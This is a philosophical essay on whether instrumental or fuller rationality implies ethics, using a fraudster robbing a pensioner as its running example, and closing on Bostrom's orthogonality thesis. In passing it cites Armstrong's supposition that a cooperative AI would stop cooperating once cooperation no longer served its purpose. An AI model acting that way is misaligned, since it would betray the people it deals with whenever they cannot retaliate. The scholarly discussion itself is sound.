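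Having an ability is different from being inclined to use it. The Harvard students could have worked out the price of the ball. In *How to Think Rationally about World Problems*, Stanovich (2018) borrows a thought experiment from Baron in which everyone in North America takes a pill that enlarges their working memory. Both psychologists expect that people would keep choosing useless medical treatments and making poor investments, only faster. This is a guess, but it illustrates what rationality could add to ability. A trickster may be able to plan a perfect fraud and still ruin it by phoning whenever he feels bored.

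### Thin and broad rationality

The social theorist Jon Elster called instrumental rationality "thin". Mongin (1991) explains in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy* that the thin theory builds on the economist's usual materials, a set of feasible options and the agent's preferences among them. The broad theory also covers whether the preferences themselves are rational.

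*A Plea for Broad Rationality* (2016), a Progress Focused blog post on Stanovich's work, illustrates the difference with a politician who wants to replace democracy with a dictatorship and wins supporters by spreading fear. He is rational under the thin theory. Stanovich makes the same point about Hitler in *How Can Science Help Us Make Better Choices?*, an essay for Big Questions Online, and treats it as a drawback of using the thin theory alone.

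People who say that no rational person would want a dictatorship may be using "rational" to mean something more like "reasonable". *The Reasonable, the Rational, and the Good* reports that people judged both rational and reasonable persons partly on moral qualities, but not on the same scale. Ordinary usage may well contain more ethics than the thin theory does, but no one can use that to derive ethics from the thin theory.

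Writers also disagree about whether the thin theory of rationality covers beliefs. Mongin puts the scrutiny of beliefs in the broad theory, while Progress Focused puts epistemic rationality in the thin one. Including it does not obviously add any ethics, since a would-be dictator with accurate beliefs about his opponents is more dangerous than one with delusions.

### Hume on reason and ends

The classic case for leaving goals out of rationality comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume. Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), argues that reason can't oppose a passion, by which he means any desire or emotion:

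1. Reasoning discovers relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, or causes and effects.
2. These discoveries don't move people who are indifferent to what they have discovered. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts or buy something.
3. Only an impulse in the opposite direction can stop an impulse to act.
4. Reason has no impulse of its own, so it can't stop a passion.

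Hume therefore calls reason "the slave of the passions". Critics usually reject step 2, because they think seeing how much a call will hurt somebody can motivate a person not to make it. Hume would reply that seeing the harm motivates only someone who already cares about other people.

He also argues that a passion doesn't represent anything, so it can't be true or false as a belief can. Anger, like thirst, isn't a claim about the world. He says a passion can be unreasonable only in that it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or leads someone to choose means that won't achieve the end. Hume could fault the trickster for phoning a widow who has no savings, or for sending her to a bank that has already closed. If she has savings and the bank is open, he can't fault the trickster's reasoning.

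Hume says he could prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger" without going against reason. He thinks it equally consistent with reason to choose his own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness. Reason doesn't favour selfishness on this view, so he isn't recommending it.

Most people feel that something in them opposes cruelty, and it often feels like reason. Hume's explanation is that some passions, such as benevolence and kindness to children, are so calm that people mistake them for reasoning. If the trickster pauses before he dials, his kindness is competing with his greed. Hume thinks such feelings are natural to human beings, so a person who reasons well about means will often behave decently, but the decency comes from kindness rather than from the reasoning.

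Hume's two faults don't cover every failure of instrumental rationality. Suppose the trickster knows he has to phone on Friday and still wants the money, but does nothing. He hasn't made any false judgement. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a review of essays by the philosopher Michael Bratman, describes a rule that covers this case. Under this rule, it is a lapse to stay committed to an objective while refusing a means clearly necessary for it.

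The rule prohibits only the combination of wanting the money and refusing the means, so the trickster could correct his lapse either by making the call or by giving up on the money. The rule therefore gives no grounds for condemning the fraud, but it doesn't require him to go through with it.

### Preferences that fit together

Most means only work some of the time, so an agent has to consider both how good a result would be and how likely it is. The standard method is to calculate the expected utility of each choice. As Müller and Cannon explain, the agent assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome of a choice, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results. A rational agent picks the choice with the highest total. This is a theory of how people should decide, and they often decide differently.

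The utilities needn't measure happiness or anything else that the agent could feel. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) that they can be derived from preferences. In the version now usual, an agent acts as if it were maximising expected utility when its preferences meet four conditions:

- **Completeness.** For any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
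- **Transitivity.** If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- **Continuity.** If it prefers A to B and B to C, there is some gamble between A and C that it likes exactly as much as B.
- **Independence.** If it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that might give it A to the same gamble with B in A's place.

An agent who violates transitivity can lose money and gain nothing. Suppose a man prefers a Ford to a Fiat, a Fiat to a Skoda and a Skoda to a Ford. A dealer can charge him a small fee for each exchange until he owns his original car again and has less money.

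A coherent agent also shouldn't change its choice when the same options are described differently, but people do. In an experiment that Stanovich describes in his essay, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. Most people prefer a programme that will certainly save 200 to one with a one-third chance of saving everyone. But most people in another group prefer the gamble when the same choice is described as 400 certain deaths or a one-third chance that nobody will die. It would be coherent to choose the certain result under both descriptions or the gamble under both, so coherence doesn't determine which programme to choose.

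*Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (Stanovich and Toplak, 2023) calls this the axiomatic approach, which defines rationality as adherence to certain kinds of consistency and coherence. None of the four conditions concerns what the options contain, so they don't require an agent to be selfish. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, John Stuart Mill first described "economic man" as self-interested, and many people still associate the theory with that figure. Hannu Nurmi objects that they confuse one thing a person might maximise, such as profit, with everything a person might maximise. A mother who gives up her career for her children can also be maximising her utility.

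### A trickster and a guardian

Suppose the trickster is choosing between two plans for robbing the pensioner. In plan A he asks for a modest transfer, which is worth 10 to him and has a 0.7 chance of working. In plan B he asks for everything, which is worth 20, but she is more likely to become suspicious, so the chance is only 0.4. If a plan fails, he gets 0.

The pensioner's niece, who acts as her guardian, learns about both plans. She has time to block only one, and he will then try the other. Her utilities are the negatives of his, so the modest theft is worth −10 to her, the larger one −20, and a failed attempt 0.

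| | If plan A goes ahead | If plan B goes ahead | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trickster | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 0.4 × 20 = 8 | B |
| Guardian | 0.7 × (−10) = −7 | 0.4 × (−20) = −8 | A |

The trickster picks plan B. The guardian would rather face plan A, so she blocks plan B. They agree about every probability, and both calculate correctly. They would also respond equally well to new evidence. If the bank started warning its customers and plan B's chance of success fell to 0.3, plan B would be worth 6 to him and −6 to her. He would switch to plan A, and she would switch to blocking it.

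The result doesn't depend on these numbers. If all the preferences of any agent that meets the four conditions are reversed, the resulting agent meets them too. It can still compare any two options, and if it prefers C to B and B to A, it also prefers C to A. Continuity and independence still hold as well. Every coherent agent therefore has a possible opposite that is just as coherent, so these conditions alone give no reason to favour the guardian over the trickster.

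These utilities can't be used to weigh his gain against her loss. Multiplying all of his by a hundred wouldn't change any of his choices, so his score of 20 for the larger theft can't be compared with her score of −20. A comparison would need a common scale, and he would also need some reason to care about their combined utility.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong makes a similar point about machines. If programmers build an AI to maximise a utility function, they can replace that function with another, and the AI will plan and analyse data in the same way to maximise the new one.

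Stanovich applies this reasoning to politics. He argues that people who disagree about how much economic growth to sacrifice for a cooler climate may differ in their values, and that making everyone more rational wouldn't bring their views closer. This seems right about thin rationality. But he also says that disputes over income inequality are not conflicts between moral and immoral people. That doesn't follow, because two positions can be equally coherent without being equally good.

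### When honesty pays

The best argument for deriving morality from instrumental rationality is compatible with all of this. It is that almost anyone, whatever they already want, will get more of it by cooperating.

Suppose a plumber and an electrician agree to do jobs in each other's houses. Each can work properly or skimp, and neither cares about the other. Each receives one of these payoffs:

| | The other works properly | The other skimps |
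|---|---|---|
| You work properly | 3 | 0 |
| You skimp | 5 | 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each person does better by skimping, whether the other works properly (5 rather than 3) or also skimps (1 rather than 0). If the two meet only once, they will both skimp and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by working properly.

Suppose they swap jobs every month, with no known last month. Each works properly until the other skimps, then skimps forever. Whether this keeps them both working properly depends on the discount factor, δ, the value of a payoff next month compared with the same payoff now. It is lower for impatient people and when the arrangement may end soon.

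- Working properly for ever is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).
- Skimping now gains 5 this month and 1 in every later month, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

The first total is at least as large as the second when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. If δ is 0.9, honesty is worth 30 and cheating 14. If δ is 0.3, honesty is worth about 4.3 and cheating about 5.4. The threat of retaliation is credible because skimping is the best response to someone who will always skimp.

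Two people with no concern for each other can deal honestly with each other for years. Gossip extends this honesty further, because a plumber who cheats one customer may lose others. Burgoyne and colleagues cite research in which poor decision-making skills predicted delinquency among adolescents. That could be partly because a lot of crime leaves the criminal worse off, though a correlation can't establish this.

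But the calculation only shows that cooperation can be rational. If the plumber and the electrician each expect the other to skimp every month, neither can gain by working properly, however patient they are. If they know which month is the last, they have no reason to work properly in it. They then have nothing to lose by skimping in the month before, and so on back to the first.

Cooperation can also harm people outside it. The trickster may have an accomplice who receives the stolen money and passes on the trickster's share. If their payoffs are the same as the tradesmen's, they will be honest with each other for the same reason the tradesmen are, while they rob pensioners.

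### Victims who can't retaliate

The pensioner is in a much weaker position than the accomplice. The trickster phones her once and she never learns who he is, so he has no future payoffs from her to lose and only compares 5 with 3.

Repeated dealings wouldn't protect her if she still couldn't retaliate. If he could take a little from her account each month without her noticing, he would get 5 every time instead of 3, and cheating would be the better choice at any discount factor. Babies, animals and people who haven't been born yet can't punish anyone who harms them either. Armstrong notes that an AI skilled in cooperation would stop cooperating once cooperation "no longer served its purpose", and a person whose honesty depended on this calculation would do the same.

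The philosopher David Gauthier tried to solve part of this problem in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) by asking which disposition it is rational to have, rather than which act is rational on each occasion. A straightforward maximiser cheats whenever she would benefit, while a constrained maximiser keeps fair bargains with people she expects to keep them too, even if she will never meet them again. Gauthier thinks people are "translucent": others can judge their dispositions imperfectly, but better than by guessing. Constrained maximisers can therefore find one another and make bargains that straightforward maximisers miss out on.

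The tradesmen's payoffs can illustrate his argument. Suppose half of the people anyone meets are constrained maximisers. Let *p* be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* the chance that one mistakes a cheat for an honest person and is exploited. In all other meetings, both people get 1.

- A constrained maximiser can expect 1 + p − 0.5q.
- A straightforward maximiser can expect 1 + 2q.

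Being constrained is better if *p* is more than 2.5 times *q*. If *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, honest people can expect 1.7 and cheats 1.4. But if *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.4, honest people can expect 1.4 and cheats 1.8.

Gauthier adds that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. He could therefore argue that even a perfectly safe fraud is irrational, because the trickster would have done better as the sort of person who doesn't commit fraud.

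Gauthier's argument extends morality to one-off encounters, but only if people can tell who is honest. The trickster prevents this by sounding exactly like an honest bank employee on the telephone, so *q* is high. The better he is at deception, the less reason the argument gives him to be honest.

Gauthier's step from dispositions to acts is also doubtful. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), imagines a man who takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that an armed robber's threats won't work on him. Taking the drug is rational even though what he does under its influence is not. Similarly, becoming a person who keeps promises may be rational even if keeping a particular promise doesn't serve one's goals.

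Gauthier's morality also depends on mutual benefit. The pensioner can probably claim its protection, since she pays taxes and belongs to the same society as the trickster. But Gauthier accepts that animals, and people too severely disabled to contribute, fall outside it. Many people would say that those who can't protect themselves have the strongest moral claims.

### What instrumental rationality adds to each definition

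Tegmark's definition concerns what an agent can do. Instrumental rationality adds that the agent uses its abilities to pursue its own goals. An honest accountant and an embezzler may be equally able to steal, but if both are instrumentally rational, only the one who wants to steal will do it.

Instrumental rationality can do a lot of good when bad thinking causes harm. Stanovich's examples include parents who don't vaccinate their children and people who text while driving. Most of them don't want to hurt anyone, and they would probably do less harm if they reasoned better about risks. But the same improvement will help a trickster rob more pensioners. He can meet every part of the combined definition, so it still fails the conduct test.

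Instrumental rationality changes Bryson's definition more than Tegmark's because it supplies the standard for "right" that Bryson's lacks, much as Russell's reading of the word did. The right thing is then whatever has the highest expected utility for the agent, so plan B was the right thing for the trickster to do.

Neither definition passes the understanding test with this addition, because the trickster can still treat the pensioner's distress purely as information for his plan. A moral realist might say that if the evidence shows that the call is wrong, epistemic rationality requires the trickster to believe so. But he could believe it and still want the money more.

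## Can a fuller rationality supply ethics?

Instrumental rationality alone gives us grounds to criticise the trickster's methods, but not his wish for the pensioner's money. Substantive rationality covers goals as well. If robbing pensioners were an irrational goal, a fully rational trickster would give it up, and a definition of intelligence that included this kind of rationality might have ethical content. Philosophers have been trying to prove something like this for about 2,400 years. Some argue that wrongdoers are mistaken or inconsistent, and others that certain goals are irrational even in someone who makes no mistakes.

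### Socrates and Kant

Socrates, as Plato portrays him in the *Protagoras* and the *Gorgias*, thought that nobody does wrong knowingly. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Everyone wants what is good for them.
2. Doing wrong is bad for the wrongdoer, and even worse than suffering wrong.
3. So anyone who does wrong has mistaken something bad for something good.
4. So a person who knew what was good would never do wrong.

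Aristotle objected that people plainly act against what they know. A smoker who buys cigarettes on the way home from a chest clinic doesn't seem to lack information. Socrates argues in the *Protagoras* that pleasures look bigger when they are close, as objects do, so on his account the smoker misjudges the cigarette when buying it. That may be true of smokers, but if only beliefs that people act on count as knowledge, step 4 is true by definition and gives the trickster no reason to change.

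The trickster will reject step 2 anyway. He has the money, sleeps well and will never go to prison. Socrates thought injustice harms the soul much as disease harms the body. But the trickster feels fine, and he would want proof that he has lost something worth having.

Immanuel Kant looked for a requirement that applies to people whatever they want and whatever is good for them. His categorical imperative is to act only on a maxim, meaning the principle behind an action, that you could also will to be a universal law. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he applies it to a man who borrows money and promises to repay it, knowing that he won't. The trickster makes a similar promise when he assures the pensioner that her savings will be safe in the new account:

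1. His maxim is to make a false promise whenever that will get him money.
2. If everyone acted on this maxim, nobody would believe such promises.
3. The pensioner would then hang up, and his promise would get him nothing.
4. So he can't consistently will both to get money by false promises and that everyone should do the same.
5. So he must not act on the maxim.

Kant objects that the trickster relies on other people's honesty while making an exception of himself. He isn't predicting that one telephone call will destroy people's trust in banks.

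The trickster might try a narrower maxim, such as lying only to recently widowed customers of one branch on Friday afternoons. If everyone followed that maxim, there would be few such calls, and most people would go on trusting their banks. Kant's defenders reply that a maxim has to state the principle a person acts on. The trickster would also call customers of another branch, or call on a Monday, so the branch and the day aren't part of his maxim. This reply rules out maxims with irrelevant details added, but not the maxim of a trickster whose sincere policy is to lie only when the lie won't damage trust.

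He could also ask why he should care about step 4, since he never wanted everyone else to do the same. Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, a set of lectures on why moral claims have authority over people, reconstructs Kant's answer:

1. A will is free only if nothing outside it determines what it does, and the person's own desires count as outside it.
2. A will still needs some principle, because it can't choose for no reason.
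3. Nothing outside the will can supply that principle, so all that the principle has to be is a law.
4. The categorical imperative demands exactly this, so it is the law of a free will.

Korsgaard accepts the argument but thinks it doesn't establish morality, because it doesn't settle whom the law has to cover. Someone could treat every passing desire as a reason, or make a law for his own life, such as always doing what serves his interests. Only a law that covers every rational being is what she calls the moral law, which permits only principles that all rational beings could act on together. So the trickster can adopt the law of self-interest and still satisfy the categorical imperative as she reads it.

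### Gewirth and Korsgaard

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to close this gap by starting from something the trickster can't give up, which is being an agent. Every agent needs freedom, meaning control over what they do, and well-being, meaning the conditions for acting successfully, such as health and security from theft. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* sets out the judgements that he thinks any rational agent has to make:

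1. My freedom and well-being are necessary goods, because I can't achieve my purposes without them.
2. So I must have them.
3. So other people should not interfere with my having them.
4. So I have a right to them.
5. My only ground for claiming this right is that I am an agent, so all agents have it.

The trickster undermines both of these goods for the pensioner. Deceiving her takes away her control over what she is doing, and robbing her leaves her less able to do other things. If Gewirth is right, the trickster contradicts himself by phoning her. Gewirth argues that the trickster has to accept her rights because of what he already claims for himself. Gewirth doesn't derive those rights from the plain fact that she is an agent, because he accepts that no "ought" follows directly from an "is".

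But needing something doesn't obviously give anyone a right to it. A striker needs the ball to score and will do everything he can to keep it, but he doesn't think defenders are wrong to tackle him. Gewirth would answer that an agent who gave up the right would have to find it acceptable for others to take goods he regards as indispensable. The striker's case suggests a reply, since he fights to keep the ball while accepting that the other side may try to take it.

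Step 5 also has a problem. In *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, Gewirth explains that the right in step 4 is only prudential at first, meaning that the agent claims it to protect his own interests. It becomes moral when he admits that every other agent has the same right. But if he bases his claim on self-interest, he may only have to admit that the pensioner has an equally good ground for hers. That gives her a reason to guard her savings without yet giving him a reason to leave them alone.

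Korsgaard finds this weakness in Gewirth's argument and in a similar one by Thomas Nagel. Her own argument begins with what people do when they reflect:

1. People can step back from a desire and ask whether it is a reason to act.
2. To answer, they need a practical identity, a description under which they value themselves, such as mother, nurse or friend.
3. They need some such identity because they are human beings, who reflect and so can't act without reasons.
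4. So anyone who acts for reasons has to value their own humanity, on which all their reasons depend.
5. Reasons are public, so other people's humanity gives me reasons too.

One can doubt step 4, because the source of something valuable needn't be valuable itself. A man who despises himself may work two jobs for his children because he thinks that they matter and he doesn't. Korsgaard could reply that he still trusts his own judgement about what is worth working for. In a later essay, *Valuing Our Humanity*, she writes that people express the value they place on themselves when they treat what is good for them as good absolutely. But the trickster can think that the money is good for him without thinking that it is good absolutely.

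Even if step 4 succeeds, it covers only the trickster's own humanity. *Valuing humanity*, a paper on Korsgaard's argument, points out that she recognises this and adds the claim about public reasons to extend the argument to other people's humanity.

### From "my agency" to "your agency"

Gewirth and Korsgaard both have to get from "I must value my agency" to "I must value yours", and consistency doesn't seem to be enough. Two chess players each have a reason to win. White should admit that Black's reason is as good as his own, but he doesn't have to help Black win. Philosophers call such reasons agent-relative, because each is a reason for one person and not for others. A reason for everybody, such as a reason to relieve anyone's agony, is agent-neutral. If the trickster's reasons are all agent-relative, he can grant that the pensioner has reasons just like his and still go on with the call.

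Korsgaard agrees that consistency can't force people to share their reasons. She appeals instead to Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that nobody could have a language that only they could ever understand, because nothing would count as using its words wrongly. She thinks reasons can't be private in this way either. If I call your name in the street, you can walk on, but you will be ignoring me and will probably feel you owe me an excuse.

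Suppose the pensioner realises what is happening and asks the trickster how he would like it if someone did this to him. Korsgaard says that the trickster can't hear the question as mere noise. That is true, but a soldier can understand an enemy's order to surrender without having any reason to obey it. Wittgenstein's argument may show that other people have to be *able* to understand my reasons, but it doesn't follow that they have to act on them.

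Korsgaard has a stronger reply. She thinks the trickster would resent being robbed, not just dislike it, and that resenting it means thinking the robber ought to stop. If he thinks others ought to stop robbing him simply because he is a person, he has to accept that he ought to stop robbing his own victim.

Many thieves would have trouble answering Korsgaard's argument. A man who is furious when his accomplice cheats him, and says the accomplice had no right to, is holding others to a standard he ignores himself. He could avoid this inconsistency only by giving up resentment. If someone robbed him, he would try to get his money back, but he wouldn't think that anyone had wronged him. Few people could live like that, and it would be a bleak life, but it isn't contradictory. The argument therefore works better against hypocrites than against consistent egoists.

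*An Adam Smithian Account of Humanity* defends a qualified version of the step from valuing my own humanity to valuing yours, without relying on public reasons. It draws on Adam Smith, who based morality on people's capacity to share one another's feelings through imagination. Most people may well come to value each other this way. But if the step depends on sympathy, someone who has none could reject it without making a mistake in reasoning.

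### Pain on a future Tuesday

The arguments so far depend on finding a contradiction in what the trickster thinks or wills. Derek Parfit argued that a goal can be irrational without such a contradiction. Hume had found fault only with the beliefs behind a desire. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit answers him by imagining a man who cares about pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, the pain hurts him as much as it would hurt anyone.

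1. The man would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one next Wednesday.
2. He has no false beliefs. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, and that he is the one it will hurt.
3. The fact that the agony will be on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.
4. Preferring the worse of two pains for no reason is irrational.
5. So a preference can be irrational without resting on any false belief.

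Parfit's objection to the man with future-Tuesday indifference is that he has no good reason to choose the greater pain, not that his tastes are odd. Parfit thinks a person could rationally want there to be parsley on the moon, because it's an appealing idea. He also says someone can have good reasons to choose the greater pain, for example to toughen himself. *examples of irrational desires* (2007), a blog post on the case, adds that the man's preference fails to treat like cases alike.

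Sharon Street defended the man in her essay "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference". Her general view of value is that what someone has reason to do depends on what follows from their own values, so a person with eccentric but coherent values isn't making a mistake. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a post on the same blog, sets out her argument and replies to it.

Street distinguishes two versions of the case. In one, the man's preferences change at midnight, so on Tuesday he regrets booking the operation. He is then almost like two people at war, which makes it hard to say that either is irrational. In the other, he stays indifferent throughout Tuesday. Street calls this man Indy and imagines that he observes his pain calmly, as a Buddhist monk might, and doesn't really suffer from it. She thinks he no longer seems so irrational once we picture him in detail.

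The blog post replies that Indy's Tuesday pains now differ from his other pains, so the case no longer tests whether a mere date can matter. In the post's revised case, Indy must choose between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday while someone tricks him into believing it is Wednesday, which would stop him from detaching himself from the pain. Choosing Wednesday would show that he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, while choosing Tuesday would make him seem as irrational as Parfit's man.

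Street could accept that Indy would choose Tuesday and still deny that the choice is a mistake, because it follows from Indy's own values. The blog post's only counterargument is an intuition, though a strong one. Most people are more confident that a date is no reason to prefer agony than they are in any theory that implies otherwise.

But even if Parfit is right, his argument doesn't show that the trickster is irrational. His closest example is another imaginary man, who gives generously to people within a mile of his home and cares little about anyone further away. Parfit calls this pattern of concern irrational too, because being just over a mile away can't make a stranger's suffering matter less. The same criticism would apply to a trickster who pitied every widow except those who banked at one branch, but not to one who pitied nobody, because that trickster would draw no such arbitrary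 line. Parfit says that having no concern for others is deplorable but may not be irrational.

Someone might object that the trickster draws an arbitrary line between himself and everyone else, because a pain is just as bad when the pensioner feels it. The trickster would reply that the cases differ because one of the pains is his. Almost everyone thinks this difference matters somewhat, while nobody cares whether a pain falls on a Tuesday. Parfit describes a theory on which rationality requires people to care about morality and other people's needs, but in *Reasons and Persons* he leaves open whether to accept that part of it.

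### Can people have reasons that don't move them?

Bernard Williams doubted that rationality could require such concern of someone who had none. Reasons usually move people. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008), two friends are deciding where to eat, and the enormous onion rings at one place attract them while the difficult parking puts them off. In *Internal and external reasons*, Williams asks whether something could be a reason for a person if it didn't, and couldn't, move them.

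His main example is Owen Wingrave, a character from a Henry James story. Owen's family tell him that he has a reason to join the army, because all his male ancestors were soldiers. He hates everything about military life, and nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist. Williams thinks that what they say is false, for the following reasons:

1. If something is a reason for Owen to act, he could act for that reason, and it would then explain his action.
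2. Only something that motivates him can explain what he intentionally does.
3. So if he has this reason, rational deliberation would lead him to be motivated by it, whatever he wanted before.
4. But deliberation has to start from motives he already has, and none of them leads to the army.
5. So Owen has no reason to join.

The same argument applies to the trickster if nothing he cares about counts against the call. Williams makes this condition quite hard to meet. He counts a person's loyalties, emotional reactions and projects among their motives, along with their desires, and he includes vividly imagining what an act would be like in deliberation. People can also be wrong about their reasons. Someone who wants a gin and tonic has no reason to drink the petrol he has mistaken for gin. If the trickster still misses his grandmother, and would no longer want to commit the fraud if he pictured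 a stranger doing it to her, he already has a reason not to make the call.

On Williams's view, a trickster with no such feelings has no such reason. Harrison and Craig (1998), in the encyclopedia entry *Internal and external reasons* (also the title of Williams's essay), explain that Williams treats justice and prudence alike. People have reason to be just only if they want to be, and reason to consider the distant future only if they happen to care about it.

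Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), agrees with Williams that reasons depend on what people would want if they were rational, but expects a very different result:

1. People have reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational.
2. Fully rational people know all the relevant facts and revise their desires until these fit together into a whole that they can justify.
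3. All fully rational people would end up with the same desires about what to do in any given situation.
4. So the trickster has the same reason to leave the pensioner alone as anyone else would have in his place.

Step 3 is the doubtful one. The trickster and the pensioner's guardian are both already coherent, yet they want opposite things. Smith can reply that justifying a desire takes more than this formal coherence. He also points out that moral argument has helped settle disputes that once seemed hopeless, such as those over slavery. This is some evidence for convergence, but most people who changed their minds about slavery could already feel sympathy for its victims, so we can't infer from it how argument would affect someone who felt none.

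T. M. Scanlon rejects Williams's starting point. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he treats a reason as a consideration that counts in favour of something, and doesn't think desires can explain what this means. He discusses Williams's example of a man who treats his wife badly and doesn't care. Williams is willing to call the man ungrateful, selfish or brutal, but not to say that he has a reason to be nicer to her. Scanlon replies that these criticisms already imply that the man fails to see reasons that apply to him.

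Scanlon would say that the pensioner's loss is a reason for the trickster not to phone, even if the trickster will never see it as one. But Scanlon reserves the word "irrational" for people who fail to follow their own judgements about reasons. If the trickster sees nothing wrong with the call, he has missed a reason without being irrational. Smith and Scanlon both think the trickster has a reason to stop, but only Smith thinks a fully rational trickster would see it.

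### Sidgwick's egoist

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick had a different worry. He thought that reason does support concern for others, but that it supports selfishness equally well. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874 and later editions), he could not reconcile the following claims:

1. Each person is separate from every other and has only one life to live, so it is reasonable for them to give their own happiness special importance.
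2. From "the point of view of the universe", nobody's happiness matters more than anybody else's, so it is also reasonable to promote everyone's.
3. These two aims sometimes conflict, unless God or something else ensures that good people are always rewarded in the end.
4. So reason can't always settle which aim a person should follow.

Suppose the trickster is completely rational, knows every fact and fully understands what the pensioner will lose. If Sidgwick is right, robbing her would be just as rational as leaving her alone. This is awkward for anyone who wants to derive ethics from rationality, because Sidgwick grants almost everything that the other arguments try to prove.

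Parfit replies that egoists can be challenged in two ways. The trickster asks why he should give up a cruise for the sake of someone else. But he also saves for his retirement, and he could equally ask why he should give up a good dinner tonight for the sake of a man who won't exist for thirty years. If he may ignore a burden because another person bears it, perhaps he may also ignore one because he will bear it at another time. Egoists have to justify treating the difference between people as all-important and the difference between times as unimportant.

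They could say that the retired man will still be him, whereas the pensioner never will be. That is a good answer if being the same person matters as much as most people suppose, which Parfit disputes later in the book. But even if his argument defeated egoism, it would not rule out morality or the view that people have most reason to do what they want now. What the trickster wants now is the money, so he could give up egoism for the second view without changing what he does.

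### Three separate claims

People who say that a fully rational being would be good are usually making several claims at once:

- **Moral truths exist.** This is what moral realists believe.
- **Reason can find them.** A person could come to know them by thinking well.
- **Finding them moves a rational agent.** Anyone rational who judges that an act is wrong will have some motive not to do it.

The first claim could be true even if the second is false. There is a fact about how many hairs Socrates had when he died, but nobody can now discover it, and some moral truths might be equally out of reach. A person can also be perfectly rational and miss a truth that others know. Parfit (2001) points out that reasons come from the facts, while rationality depends on what someone believes. If you falsely believe your hotel is on fire, it may be rational to jump into the canal, though you have no reason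 to. Similarly, the courier who collects the pensioner's bank card may be quite rational if he sincerely believes he works for the bank, even though he is helping a thief.

The third claim is about moral motivation, and the first two don't imply it. In *Machines and Moral Judgment*, an essay on whether machines could make moral judgements of their own, the philosopher Jacob Sparks explains why moral motivation is puzzling. Moral judgements resemble beliefs, because people try to get them right, but they also resemble desires, because people tend to act on them. According to a widely held theory named after Hume, nothing can be both a belief and a desire. Some philosophers therefore treat moral judgements as beliefs that don't motivate anyone by themselves. If they are right, the trickster could know that the call is wrong and feel no reluctance.

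J. L. Mackie used the third claim to attack the first. As Korsgaard reports his argument, an objective value would have to both tell people what to do and make them do it, and nothing else in the universe does that. Korsgaard answers that people and animals do both when they cry for help. A realist can avoid Mackie's argument more simply by denying that moral truths have to motivate anyone. But then a rational person might know the moral truth and ignore it.

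Smith keeps the connection but makes it depend on rationality. Someone who judges that an act is wrong will be motivated not to do it, unless they are irrational, as a severely depressed person might be. A rational trickster would therefore have some motive to put the phone down, but he might still want the money more. His moral motive would have to be the stronger one to guarantee that he hangs up, and if Sidgwick is right, reason doesn't ensure that it will be.

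How much ethics a definition of intelligence would gain from an added requirement of rationality therefore depends on what the requirement includes:

| What the added rationality includes | Does it guarantee a grasp of moral reasons? | Does it guarantee moral conduct? |
|---|---|---|
| Moral truths exist, but the agent may miss them | No | No |
| The agent also recognises them | Yes | No |
| Recognising them also gives the agent some motive | Yes | No, because another motive may be stronger |
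| That motive also prevails whenever an act is wrong | Yes | Yes |

Müller (2022) calls ethics "part of an advanced theory of rational choice" in *On the role of ethics in (meta)cognition*. This is true if the theory includes at least the second row of the table, but not if it is the expected-utility theory that economists normally use.

With everything in the last row added, Tegmark's definition would cover only agents that can accomplish complex goals and never act wrongly in pursuing them. The trickster would no longer qualify, but only because of the added rationality, since his ability to accomplish complex goals would not have changed.

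The addition could fit Bryson's definition more naturally, since "the right thing" could mean whatever the balance of reasons supports, with moral reasons always prevailing. But she defines intelligence as a capacity, and the trickster could have that capacity without using it, so the definition would also have to require agents to use it.

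## Can an agent that reflects on its goals keep bad ones?

The trickster may never have thought hard about whether the money is worth wanting. Perhaps a much cleverer agent couldn't avoid the question, and would give up a bad goal after thinking about it. Recent philosophical debate on this has mainly been about machines, and much of it concerns the orthogonality thesis and what "intelligence" means in it.

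### How much of the thesis follows from a definition?

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent could have more or less any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. For example, a brilliant machine could want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, or only to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom thinks people underestimate this variety because they judge all minds by human ones. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but they are very similar compared with the full range of possible minds.

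The words "more or less" leave room for some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "the capacity for instrumental reasoning", which covers prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve goals. He chose this meaning because he wants to know what powerful machines would do, and a machine could be very powerful without being reasonable or good.

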